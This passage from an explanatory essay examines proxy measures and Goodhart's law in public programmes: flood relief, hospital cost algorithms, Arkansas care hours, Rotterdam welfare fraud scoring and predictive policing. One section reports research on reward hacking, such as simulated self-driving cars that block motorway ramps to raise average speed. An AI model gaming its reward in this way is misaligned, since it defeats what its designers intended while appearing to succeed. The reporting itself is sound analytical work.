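The most likely *v* is the one that makes v² ÷ 2a + (p − v)² ÷ 2b as small as possible. Setting the derivative to zero gives v ÷ a = (p − v) ÷ b, and therefore

v = p × a ÷ (a + b)

For a fixed score, the density is a bell curve in *v*. A bell curve peaks at its average, so the formula gives both the most likely need and the expected need.

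If both variances are 1, a household with a score of 3 has an expected need of 1.5, because on average half of its score is noise. A higher score still indicates a higher expected need, so the order of households stays the same, and an agency can correct the exaggeration by halving every score. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of AI agents that act inside the world they reason about, describes this form of Goodhart's law as apparently the easiest to beat for that reason. But the correction only works if the agency knows how noisy its scores are.

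Now suppose the government uses the same score for a second population with patchier records, such as tenants whose losses inspectors rarely see. True need varies as much as before, but the variance of the noise is 4:

| | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of true need | 1 | 1 |
| Variance of noise | 1 | 4 |
| Expected need at a score of 3 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| Share of households scoring above 3 | 1.7% | 9.0% |
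| Average need of those households | 1.75 | 0.81 |

The same score of 3 now corresponds to an expected need of 0.6. If the two populations are the same size and the government puts them on one list, about 84% of the households scoring above 3 will come from the second, because their records are worse. A household in the first population with a score of 2 has a higher expected need (1.0) than a household in the second with a score of 3, but it ranks lower.

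An audit of the tool in the first population would not reveal this problem. Selbst and co-authors use the term "portability trap" for the general danger that a model carries assumptions from the setting it was built in. Here the assumption is that the noise has a variance of 1, and perhaps nobody wrote it down. The flood tool would carry a more important assumption into its new use, that people report their needs in full. They have reason to do so only while a high score brings help.

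Noise can also depend on need. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, drop the assumption that the two are independent. If *c* is their covariance, which is negative when noise tends to lower the scores of people in greater need, the fraction *a* ÷ (*a* + *b*) becomes

(a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

Suppose the score counts relief claims, but the households in greatest need file few because they are ill or cut off. With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and *c* = −1.5, the fraction is −0.25. A household with a score of 3 has an expected need of −0.75, which is below average, so the agency would do better to start with the lowest scores. Majka and El-Mhamdi exclude this case by assuming that the goal varies more than the noise, which keeps the fraction positive. An agency that applies its score to a new population with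 poor records can't safely make that assumption.

### What an objective leaves out

Even a perfectly accurate measure can do harm if it omits something that people value. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) analyses this with a mathematical model of a person and a robot. The person wants more of several attributes of the world, but the robot's objective includes only some of them. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. The robot increases its objective step by step, as far as possible.

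They prove that if this process settles down, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could improve its score by lowering it slightly and using the freed resources to raise an attribute in its objective, so the process would not yet have settled. This happens even though the objective doesn't reward lowering the omitted attribute itself.

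An invented relief budget illustrates the process. An agency has $100m to divide between evacuation and care for people who can't leave home. Each has diminishing returns, so the value of each service is the square root of the money spent on it, in millions. The agency's software tries to maximise only the value of evacuation:

| Evacuation | Home care | What the software maximises | Total value |
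|---|---|---|---|
| $10m | $90m | 3.2 | 12.6 |
| $30m | $70m | 5.5 | 13.8 |
| $50m | $50m | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| $70m | $30m | 8.4 | 13.8 |
| $90m | $10m | 9.5 | 12.6 |
| $100m | $0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

The software's score rises in every row. Total value rises with it until the money is evenly split, and then falls below where it started. An agency that tested the software only on the first three rows would conclude that the score was a good proxy for total value.

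Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove a stronger result, that the person's total value can fall without limit. This requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction becomes impossible or undesirable, as happens with suitably diminishing returns. It also requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall very low. The relief budget doesn't meet this second condition, because spending on home care can't go below zero and total value never falls below 10.0.

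A contribution metric is an objective that leaves out a lot. If the government halved public spending in C, the district's ratio of tax to spending would double from 0.25 to 0.5, and the metric would improve no matter what the residents had lost. The theorem becomes relevant when a government keeps using the ranking to move money, since a ranking alone takes nothing from anyone.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to avoid the harm. The first is to require the robot to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they are. Any gain in its objective is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. The second is for people to revise the objective as conditions change, each time naming the attributes that matter most at the time. In the relief example, an official who reviewed the budget after every $20m moved would stop at the even split. This works only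 if the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often people review it. If the robot might waste resources freely, the safest policy in the model is to switch it off at once.

Revising the objective is an awkward remedy for the flood tool, because the government did the same thing when it turned a list of districts in danger into a list of districts that cover their own costs. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the person who revises the objective has fixed values and wants the robot to serve them better. The proof doesn't apply to an owner who revises the objective because they now want something else. The paper also leaves for future work the case in which several people want different things, which is normal in a regional government.

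### When a proxy stops tracking the aim

An AI system learns to maximise a number called the reward, which is a proxy for what its designers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when the system scores well on this proxy but does badly at what the designers wanted. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) argue in *Correlated Proxies* that designers choose a proxy with some ordinary pattern of behaviour in mind, and they base their definition of reward hacking on that idea.

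Under one definition of reward hacking, a number counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation *r* with the true reward across the situations and actions that occur under a base policy, meaning ordinary behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

One of their tests simulates road traffic with a few self-driving cars among human drivers. The true aim is to shorten everyone's journey, and the proxy is average speed. When people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. The self-driving cars, optimised for average speed, learned to block the motorway's entry ramps. Traffic on the motorway then flowed freely, which raised the average speed, while the cars on the ramps didn't move.

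Laidlaw and colleagues ran five such tests. Their results, in units of true reward where higher is better, were:

| Test | Proxy | Ordinary behaviour | Optimised, no penalty | Optimised, with penalty | Trained on the true aim |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | Average speed | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Omits the political cost of some decisions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
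| Insulin doses (thousands) | Puts the cost of insulin first | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | A smaller, less robust grading model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 | Not tested |
| Tomato-watering robot | Also rewards standing in a sprinkler where all the plants look watered | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Every system did worse than ordinary behaviour when it optimised the proxy without a penalty. The penalty discourages a system from reaching situations that are rare under the base policy. Its strength is proportional to √(1 − *r*²), where *r* is the correlation, so a system with a weaker proxy has to stay closer to ordinary behaviour. This factor is 0.44 for a correlation of 0.9 and 0.87 for a correlation of 0.5.

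The penalty helped in all five tests, but only slightly in the pandemic simulation, where training on the true reward did far better. All five tests were simulations, and the table gives results for the penalty strength that worked best. Finding that strength requires measuring the true reward, and an agency that could measure it would not need a proxy.

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) tries to reduce reliance on any single proxy by training a system to do as well as it can under the worst true reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. It reports better worst-case results than the earlier method. The guarantee holds only if the true reward has that correlation, and only for behaviour the base policy has covered.

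The flood tool's relief-cost score would easily meet the first part of Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. Across the three invented districts, relief cost per resident has a correlation of 0.94 with the share of residents who would die in a flood, though three districts are far too few for a real estimate. If an official ranks by the lowest cost instead, the correlation becomes −0.94. Laidlaw and colleagues specifically exclude such a case from reward hacking. Maximising the negative of the true reward would also make the true reward fall, but they exclude it because nobody could reasonably have taken that number for a proxy.

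By that definition, a tool that ranks the districts with the lowest relief costs first has not hacked its reward if the government now aims to save money, because low relief cost is a sensible proxy for that aim. Only someone who still holds the original aim would consider the ranking a failure.

### How much optimisation can a proxy take?

The theory behind Goodhart's law doesn't support the claim that every target ruins its measure, and recent work describes exceptions. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case "benign" when the proxy becomes less informative at high scores but the goal keeps improving. Under their assumptions, this happens when need and noise are normally distributed.

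For the households with noise variance 1, the correlation between score and true need is 0.71 across the whole population but only about 0.31 among those scoring above 3. The average need of these high scorers is still well above everyone else's, so the score is good at separating households in serious need from the rest but poor at ranking the neediest. That is a reason to use such a score as a pass mark, as FEMA does with its benefit-cost ratio, and to choose among those who pass by some other means.

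Noise does more harm when it occasionally produces enormous errors, because selecting more strictly can then make the selection worse. Imagine 10,000 households whose true needs range evenly from $0 to $10,000, and a clerk who adds two zeros to one record in every 1,000. If the agency helps the 1,000 households with the highest recorded needs, their average true need is about $9,500, and the ten bad records hardly matter. If it helps only the top ten, almost all of their records will contain clerical errors, and their average true need will be about $5,000.

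El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) study the general version of this problem in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. When extreme errors are more common than extreme values of the goal (the errors have a "heavier tail"), then among the top scores, a higher score can mean a lower value of the goal. In one of Majka and El-Mhamdi's cases, the largest errors occur where the goal is small, and the expected value of the goal falls towards zero as the score rises. But *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which reviews these results, notes that optimisation remains useful when the goal has the heavier tail. For example, if a few households actually lose a hundred times as much as their neighbours, the top of the list will mostly be right.

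An agency can therefore learn something by checking its most extreme records, which takes little work because there are few of them. It can't settle the question by checking ordinary cases, because errors that are rare across the whole population can dominate the top ten.

Experiments with language models by Gao and colleagues also suggest that moderate optimisation can help. As a model trained harder against a proxy for human judgement, the true quality of its answers first improved and then declined, while the proxy score kept rising. *The Veto Variable* (2026) cautions that a second grading model stood in for human judgement in these experiments, so the "true" quality was an approximation.

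Sorting three districts by expected deaths is very mild optimisation. The software chooses among three options, changes nothing in the districts and tries no new strategies. The theory gives little reason to expect that list to fail just because officials act on it, at least until the districts learn to influence their own figures. The contribution ranking doesn't need heavy optimisation either. It would put C last the first time anyone ran it, because of what the government chose to rank by.

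### Would better data fix it?

One way to tell a failure of measurement from a change in what people want is to imagine perfect data. Suppose the agency removes all noise, records everything relevant to need and catches every false claim. If the problem disappears, it was a problem of measurement. Perfect data would eliminate the inspector's overestimates, the formula's errors in deep water, and the mistakes a health system makes when it treats past costs as a sign of need.

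The reversed ranking gets worse as the data improves. Take two households, one with a true need of 3 and the other with a true need of 1. The needier household gets the higher score about 76% of the time when the noise variance is 4, 92% when it is 1, and 100% when there is no noise. Better data therefore makes the needier household more likely to come first if a high score brings help, but more likely to come last if officials treat a high score as a burden.

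In practice the two kinds of failure are harder to separate, partly because the original aim may never have been clear. In this field's models, a true goal exists before anyone measures it, whether as a function, a fixed set of preferences or a hidden reward. Public programmes often have no such goal. FEMA, for example, could not have used better income data to determine which exponent to use in its distributional weights.

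A change of aim can also look like an improvement in measurement. In the invented amendments, officials cited the quality of the data both when they stopped counting deaths and when they added tax records. But however accurate they are, damage records leave out deaths and tax records contain nothing about floods.

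## What happens when cost or past casework stands in for need?

Hospitals and welfare offices keep good records of what they spent and whom they investigated, because they have to account for both, but they rarely have good records of what people needed. So developers who want to predict need often train models on spending or casework instead. American hospitals did this to find their sickest patients. Arkansas used a formula built on past care use to set hours of home care, and Rotterdam used old investigations to decide which welfare recipients to investigate next.

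### Equal illness, unequal cost

Many American health systems offer patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. The help is expensive, so hospitals use commercial software to choose who gets it. By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people in the United States each year. In *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) studied one of the most widely used of these tools, with access to its inputs, scores and objective function.

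The tool uses a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, drugs and costs but not race, to predict its target variable, the cost of the patient's care in the following year. At the hospital in the study, the system automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored above the 97th percentile. If they scored above the 55th, it prompted their doctors to consider the programme.

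The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, using records from 2013 to 2015. Among patients scored at the 97th percentile, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and White patients had 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score. The researchers then simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier White patients above the threshold for automatic selection with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of those selected rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

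The tool predicted cost well for both groups. At the median score, care went on to cost $5,147 a year for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. As with relief costs in the flood example, checking the tool's accuracy would have revealed little wrong. But among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, care for Black patients cost $1,801 less a year. Comparing average costs would have hidden this gap, because Black patients were sicker overall and their care cost more, $8,442 against $7,540 for White patients.

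Everyone in the study had insurance, so a lack of it can't explain the gap. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poorer patients find it harder to get to a doctor or take time off work, and that discrimination and distrust also keep Black patients from getting care. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor took up more preventive care. The spending pattern fits these explanations. At the same level of illness, Black patients had lower costs for specialists and surgery but higher costs for emergency visits and dialysis.

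Predicting cost was still a reasonable choice. The programme aims partly to save money, insurers record costs precisely, and the Society of Actuaries had judged ten leading tools by how well they predicted cost. To find out how much the choice mattered, the researchers trained three new models in the same way and changed only the target variable. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3%:

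| Target variable | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Cost of emergency visits and hospital stays | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Number of active chronic illnesses | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Selecting patients by illness instead of total cost nearly doubles the share who are Black. The selected group's share of spending falls by about a quarter, and its share of illness rises by about 40%. A hospital could defend using total cost (the first row) if it mainly wants to control spending, or illness (the last row) if it wants to reach the sickest patients.

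The researchers took their results to the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients across the country. At the same scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than White patients. The researchers and the manufacturer then changed only the model's target, to one that combined predicted health with predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

This was a test on existing records, and in 2019 the wider rollout was still a plan. The new target may also understate some people's illness, since patients who seldom see a doctor receive fewer diagnoses. The repair also depended on the manufacturer agreeing that the tool should find ill people. An insurer that wanted to avoid expensive customers would have had no reason to change the target, because the original tool already predicted cost well.

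### From average use to a weekly limit

Arkansas used a measure of resource use to decide how much care each person would get. Resource Utilization Groups sort people who need long-term care by how much care similar people tend to use. *Comparing the case-mix of frail older people at home* describes a version for residential care, which managers use for tasks such as setting staff levels.

Arkansas probably used a home-care version of the tool, not the nursing-home one. *Resource Utilization Groups in transitional home care* (Bolster-Foucault and Holyoke, 2023) dates a separate home-care version to 2000. It has 23 groups, the same number that Arkansas used. The more important change was in what the groups were used to decide.

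A nurse first asks each person about their illnesses, treatments and ability to manage daily tasks, which took more than 280 questions in Arkansas. Software then assigns the person to one of seven categories, such as "special care", "impaired cognition" or "reduced physical functions", and to a group within that category based on how much help they need with daily life. Researchers give each group a weight, which is its average care use relative to that of the whole population. *Signs of Inequality?* reports a set of weights from Ontario that run from 0.49 to 5.15, so people in the highest group use about ten times as much care on average as people in the lowest.

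Such averages help a manager who is planning for hundreds of clients, because some will need more than the average and others less. For one client the differences don't cancel out. According to *Signs of Inequality?*, the home-care groups had explained between 37% and 44% of the variation in care use in various countries. Suppose weekly care use has a standard deviation, a measure of its spread, of 10 hours. If the groups explain a share *R*² of the variance, the typical spread within a group is

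10 × √(1 − *R*²)

With *R*² at 0.40, the standard deviation within a group is 7.7 hours a week. If care use within a group follows a bell curve, about a quarter of its members use at least five hours a week more than the group's average. Bolster-Foucault and Holyoke found that the groups explained only 23% of the variance among people who had recently left hospital in Ontario. That would leave a standard deviation of 8.8 hours.

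Those percentages also cover paid and unpaid care together. The Ontario clients received an average of 74 hours of paid care and about 350 hours from family and friends over roughly 14 weeks. Two people with the same disabilities can fall into the same group even if one lives alone and the other has a daughter who helps every day. A state that gives both the same number of paid hours leaves the person who lives alone with much less care.

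The Arkansas programme, ARChoices, provides home care through Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes. It serves people whose disabilities are severe enough to qualify for a nursing home. State nurses decided how many hours of care each person received until January 2016, when the Arkansas Department of Human Services, which runs the programme, gave each group a fixed number of hours, which nurses could not change. The department says federal officials approved the programme on the understanding that the department would use "an objective tool" to allocate hours. According to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette, a lawyer for the beneficiaries disputed that federal rules required an algorithm.

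A federal appeals court later noted that almost half of the beneficiaries then lost some of their care (Smith 2022, *Elder v. Gillespie*). Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices*, a briefing by the lawyers who sued the state, puts the figure at 47%, or about 4,000 people. About a hundred people came to those lawyers over a year. Most of them had been receiving at least 40 hours of care a week and had lost 20% to 60% of those hours. People with large cuts are more likely to look for a lawyer, so the typical cut may have been smaller. The lawyers said the department had released no data on the size of the cuts or of the increases that other people received, so it is unclear whether the formula reduced care overall or mostly moved it from one person to another.

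According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the department admitted in court documents that it had lost the data behind the hours it set. The responsible director and his senior staff testified that they could not explain the algorithm. The lawsuits also exposed mistakes. The Markup (2020) reports that the software vendor had not properly accounted for diabetes and cerebral palsy, which lowered the hours of hundreds of people. A programmer could correct these mistakes, but the software would still give everyone in a group the same hours.

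The courts mostly ruled on what the state had told people. In November 2016 a federal judge found that the department's letters to beneficiaries did not properly explain the cuts, and ordered the department to give its reasons in plain terms. Seven beneficiaries then sued in state court over how the department had adopted the formula. According to Justia's summary of a later ruling in that case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood*, they alleged they had lost an average of 43% of their hours.

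The judge stopped the cuts for those seven people in February 2017, and the state's high court unanimously upheld his order that November, according to the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's *DHS to appeal ban on formula; algorithm pared home-based care* (2018). In May 2018 the judge barred the department from using the formula for anyone until it adopted the rule properly. Its public notice had not explained the nature and significance of the change.

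In 2019 the department switched to another assessment that also used an algorithm. Three people who had been receiving 30 to 33 hours of care a week lost some or all of it under the new assessment. The department conceded that it had wrongly stopped their benefits while they waited for appeal hearings, and in 2022 the appeals court allowed their lawsuit to continue.

None of these rulings decided whether either formula measured need correctly. These grounds alone would not have stopped a state from keeping a formula that measured need badly, as long as it gave proper notice.

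### What an old case file records

In Arkansas, a nurse's record of someone's difficulties could lead to more care, but similar records in Rotterdam could lead to an investigation. The city pays welfare to about 30,000 people, and between 2017 and 2021 it used a model to score their risk of breaking the rules. Each year it investigated roughly the 1,000 people with the highest scores. Officials could check their bank statements or visit their homes, where they reportedly counted toothbrushes, and recipients could lose part of their benefit over a small error.

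Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained the model and its code under freedom-of-information laws. It also got the training data, which the city had disclosed by accident. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), an article from the same investigation, the data covered 12,707 people whom the city had investigated. The model was trained to predict whether investigators had found a breach of the rules.

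The city found breaches in about half of the cases in the files, but in only about 21% of the recipients it chose at random. The files overstate the rate because the city also investigated people after anonymous tips, or checked whole categories, such as all men in a particular postcode.

Suppose that 21% of people in each of two neighbourhoods break the rules. The city investigates 1,000 people chosen at random in one neighbourhood, and 1,000 people in the other after tips that are right half the time. Its files will show 210 breaches in the first neighbourhood and 500 in the second, and a model trained on them will rate people in the second as more than twice as likely to break the rules. Rotterdam declined to explain in detail how it had selected the people in its training data, so outsiders can't tell which groups this affected. The city also trained later versions of the model partly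 on cases that earlier versions had selected, so earlier selections influenced later ones.

The files included very few people from some groups. A representative sample would have included about 880 people under 27, but the data had only 52. Age was still the most important variable in the model, and being young raised a person's score.

The city also counted honest mistakes and deliberate fraud as the same thing. Welfare recipients must immediately report even small changes in their income or living situation, through a process many of them don't understand. Someone who reads Dutch poorly may make more mistakes on the forms, and the model would learn to treat poor Dutch as a sign of fraud.

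To test the model, Lighthouse Reports made copies of the training data that differed only in chosen characteristics. In one copy everyone was a man, for example, and in another everyone was a woman. It ran the model on each copy and counted how many people had scores above the high-risk threshold:

| People compared | How likely the model was to flag the first group, relative to the second |
|---|---|
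| Women and men | 1.25 times |
| People with poor Dutch and people with strong Dutch | 2.2 times |
| Mothers in financial difficulty and men with the opposite characteristics | Almost 3 times |
| Migrant mothers and single Dutch men | More than 5 times |

These results show what drove the scores, but they don't prove the scores were wrong. If one group breaks the rules more often, an accurate model will flag it more often. Lighthouse Reports could not check this because the city withheld the outcomes of the investigations. Rotterdam accepted the overall findings and said its own tests had led to similar conclusions. The city changed the variables four times before suspending the model in 2021.

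The model also used caseworkers' notes, although the caseworkers' manual did not mention that it would. Of its 315 variables, 54 recorded caseworkers' subjective judgements, including comments on a person's appearance. One field held general comments, which the system reduced to 1 if a caseworker had written anything and 0 if not, so praise and criticism had the same effect. A caseworker might record a client's money problems in order to help, but people in financial difficulty were more than twice as likely to be in the high-risk group. This is closer to the flood case than the hospital tool is, because information about a person's difficulties counted against them.

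The model was 50% more accurate at predicting fraud than random selection, according to the city's own evaluation. If that refers to the share of investigations that find a breach, about 32 in every 100 would find one, compared with 21 under random selection. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who reviewed the results for the journalists, called the model "essentially random guessing". That seems a little harsh, since ten extra breaches per hundred investigations would be a real gain for the city. But the breaches include paperwork errors, and 68 of the 100 people investigated would have done nothing wrong. Random selection would burden more innocent people, 79 in every 100, but it would not single out migrants or mothers.

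### Would caseworkers do better?

If an agency stops using a score, somebody still has to make the decision. Two nurses can visit the same person and recommend different hours of care, and a tired official may be stricter in the afternoon than in the morning. A formula should at least give the same result for the same answers. It is also easier to examine. Lighthouse Reports could change one fact about thousands of people and run the model again, which nobody can do with a caseworker's past decisions.

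The hospital study has some evidence on how well people correct a flawed score. Doctors could consider things the tool had missed, and 19.2% of the patients who joined the programme were Black. Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have made that share 18.3%, and their statistical test puts the difference well within the range of chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%, and using predicted health alone instead of the cost score would have raised it to 29.2%.

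On these figures, a better target would have done much more than the doctors' judgement did. But the simulations leave out practical reasons a patient might not have joined. The doctors also worked from a list the tool had already ranked by cost, so the study doesn't show how they would have chosen without it.

The Arkansas case weakens the claim that formulas are consistent. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas, the state's software and the founder of the classification system produced different results for the same client in a federal trial. It is unclear how consistent the nurses were before 2016, so the case doesn't establish which method was fairer. But clients lost something when nobody had discretion, because a nurse who saw that a client needed more help than others in the same group could no longer add hours.

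Amsterdam tried to build a fairer welfare model than Rotterdam's. The city adjusted the model to remove a bias against migrants that had appeared in early tests. When officials tested it on new applications, it was biased against other groups instead, and the city abandoned it. A correction that works on old case files may fail on the next group of applicants.

Britain still uses a similar model. The Department for Work and Pensions lends money to people who are waiting for their first payment of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Auditors estimated that people made about 100,000 fraudulent claims for these advances, worth between £98m and £147m, in the first year and a half of online applications. Since 2021 a model has picked out the riskiest requests, and a member of staff decides whether to approve each one.

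Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, reports the department's first figures on the model's results. Over three years the model directly saved less than £5m, and staff rejected about 7,000 of the requests it flagged. That is around 2,300 a year, compared with 1.4 million advances paid in 2024–25. Annual losses to this kind of fraud had fallen to between zero and £60m by then, but the department attributes much more of the fall to its other controls than to the model. It has not disclosed what the model cost, so the public can't tell whether it has paid for itself. The department also claims the model is three times better at identifying fraud risk, but in the statement Trendall quotes, it doesn't say what the model was compared with.

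The department's fairness analysis had mixed results. The model was more likely to refer foreign nationals for review than British ones, but staff rejected a similar share of the referrals in both groups. This suggests the additional referrals were about as well founded as the rest, provided the staff were unbiased. But they can still burden honest foreign applicants more than honest British ones. If the model refers 20 of every 1,000 foreign applicants and 10 of every 1,000 British ones, and staff reject half of each, ten honest foreign applicants per thousand face an extra check, compared with five British ones.

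The results by age are harder to defend, because the model was more likely to refer people aged 35 and over even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. The department concluded that the model "is not working as effectively as we would expect" and plans to retrain it. The department has fully measured the potential for discrimination only by age, because it has too little data on other protected characteristics.

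Retraining will help only if the new target is better than the old one. If the department used staff rejections as the target, the model would learn to predict which requests staff reject, and some of those requests may have been honest.

Random checks would give a welfare office a better record, because suspicion plays no part in who is chosen, but they are expensive. At Rotterdam's breach rate of 21%, a city would need to investigate about 2,400 people at random to find 500 breaches, more than twice as many people as the model usually selected in a year. About 1,900 of those investigated at random would have broken no rule. The city would still have to decide whether a late form and a deliberate lie count as the same kind of breach.

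## What happened when working systems were given a different job?

The American hospital tool and Rotterdam's welfare model were flawed from the start. Other systems did one job reasonably well before people used them, or parts of them, for another. American police departments bought crime forecasts made with a statistical method developed for earthquakes. Officials in the Chinese city of Zhengzhou used a Covid app against bank customers, the US immigration agency rewrote a rule in its detention software, and Togo used phone records to find people who needed cash.

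### Earthquake statistics and burglary

An earthquake makes others nearby more likely for a while. Seismologists forecast these aftershocks by adding a temporary risk after each earthquake to the area's normal rate. Burglary follows a similar pattern, because burglars often return to a house or street they know. *Self-Exciting Point Process Modeling of Crime* (Mohler, Short and colleagues, 2011) adapted the earthquake model to 5,376 burglaries reported in part of Los Angeles in 2004 and 2005. The model attributed about 13% of them to an earlier burglary nearby, and 63% of those were repeat burglaries of the same house.

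The company PredPol, later renamed Geolitica, sold software built on this idea to police departments. Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, give its formula for the expected crime rate in one small area at time *t*:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

The background rate is μ, and the sum covers every past crime in the area, with *tᵢ* the time of each. On average each crime sets off θ more, and ω determines how fast the extra risk fades. Suppose an area normally has 0.02 burglaries a day, θ is 0.2 and ω is 0.1 per day. Just after a burglary the expected rate doubles to 0.04. It falls to about 0.03 after a week and is almost back to normal after a month.

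The earthquake method worked for burglary when Mohler and colleagues tested it on past records from one large city. They divided the area into squares 200 metres wide and, for each day of 2005, flagged the 10% with the highest expected rates, using only data from earlier days. The flagged squares contained 660 of the year's 2,627 burglaries, or 25%. Squares flagged by a standard hotspot map, which counts recent crimes nearby but has no background rate, contained 547. Squares chosen at random would have contained about 263.

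A seismometer registers an earthquake whether or not anyone forecast it. Police, though, find more crime where they patrol, so a forecast that decides where they patrol also influences the records used to make the next forecast.

### When patrols shape the records

In 2016 Kristian Lum and William Isaac simulated what would happen if police in Oakland, California, used PredPol to look for drug crime. They combined police records with a model population of drug users based on public health surveys. According to a summary by Ensign and colleagues, the software kept sending police back to the same neighbourhoods, and its forecasts moved far from the true pattern of drug use.

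Ensign and colleagues explain this with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two neighbourhoods. Each ball stands for a recorded crime, and its colour shows which neighbourhood the crime happened in. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the neighbourhood of that colour. If the officer finds a crime there, the officer adds another ball of the same colour. When both neighbourhoods have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends on the starting balls and on luck, so the officer never learns that the rates are equal.

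Now suppose a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in A and an 11% chance in B. If A's share of the balls is *x*, the chance that the next recorded crime comes from A is

0.10x ÷ (0.10x + 0.11(1 − x))

This is smaller than *x* whenever both colours are in the urn. So, on average, A's share of new records is lower than its share of old ones, and it keeps shrinking. Ensign and colleagues prove that in the end the officer goes only to B, although B has just a tenth more crime.

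The end can take a very long time to reach. A's count grows roughly in proportion to B's count raised to the power 10/11. If each neighbourhood starts with 100 balls, A's share falls from a half to a quarter only after about 24 million recorded crimes. The loop works faster when crime rates differ more or when the software stops using old records, as PredPol does. In one simulation with Oakland data, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing each day. Allocating police in proportion to crime would have sent 56.7% of them to the neighbourhood with more crime, but within 1,000 simulated days nearly all of them went there.

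Reports from residents weaken the loop, because people call the police whether or not an officer is nearby. If reports and police discoveries count equally, and residents report crime at its true rate everywhere, the equations for the urn without forgetting give a share of about 60% of patrols for the busier Oakland neighbourhood, fairly close to the correct 56.7%. But when Ensign and colleagues simulated PredPol itself, it seemed prone to the loop even with many reports from residents.

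The danger is therefore greatest for offences that police mostly discover themselves, such as drug possession. Police usually learn about burglary, the crime Mohler and colleagues studied, from victims. A department that moved the software from burglary to drugs would be changing the software's job a second time, even if the formula stayed the same.

Ensign and colleagues also propose filtering the data without changing the software. If 90% of patrols go to A, the department discards 90% of the records of crimes its officers discover there, and 10% of the records from B. If crime rates are equal, the two neighbourhoods then contribute equally to the data. The repair worked in their simulations, but they warn that it might fail if police discoveries and residents' reports don't reflect the true crime rates.

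### The forecasts in Plainfield

In *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), The Markup checked Geolitica's forecasts for Plainfield, New Jersey, a city of about 54,000 people. Each forecast named a type of crime, a police shift and a box about 500 feet wide. The journalists excluded the 129 forecasts where an officer had visited the box, because the visit might have prevented the predicted crime. That left 23,631 forecasts from February to December 2018.

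Fewer than 100 of Geolitica's forecasts matched a reported crime. The success rate was 0.6% for robberies and serious assaults, which the software combined, and 0.1% for burglaries. These rates make the software look worse than it was, because it issued about 80 forecasts a day in a city with only about one relevant crime a day. Even if every crime had matched exactly one forecast, the success rate would have been only 1.4%.

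A more informative measure is the share of crimes the software anticipated, which was 34 out of 336, or 10%, even though the journalists enlarged the boxes to 600 feet to allow for imprecise addresses. The Markup judged this slightly better than throwing darts at a map. The check is limited because it covers one city and many victims never report a crime.

Plainfield also had little data for an aftershock model to use. The test area in Los Angeles had about seven burglaries a day, while Plainfield had one every two or three days. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible At Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that after police in Elgin, Illinois, told Geolitica about their officers' doubts, the company said the software might not be very effective where there was little crime. Plainfield could have compared a few months of forecasts with its own crime reports before paying $20,500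 for the first year.

Plainfield's police said they never used the forecasts to direct patrols, so the software probably did little harm there beyond its cost. For the same reason, we can't tell from Plainfield whether a feedback loop happens in practice. The Markup had earlier found that in 38 places the software disproportionately predicted crime in poorer, Black and Latino neighbourhoods. This could happen without any feedback from patrols, since national surveys suggest that Black, Latino and poorer victims are more likely than others to report a crime.

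By late 2023, Geolitica was preparing to shut down, though it had not announced this publicly. Another police technology company, SoundThinking, hired its engineers and took over its customers. SoundThinking said it had not bought Geolitica's code for predicting crime.

### Red health codes in Henan

During the Covid pandemic, people in China had to show a coloured code on their phones to enter public places. A red code was meant for people who were infected or had been in close contact with someone who was. In April 2022, four rural banks in Henan province stopped customers from withdrawing their savings. Some depositors set out for Zhengzhou, the provincial capital, to get their money back or to protest at the banking regulator. In June, many of them found their codes had turned red.

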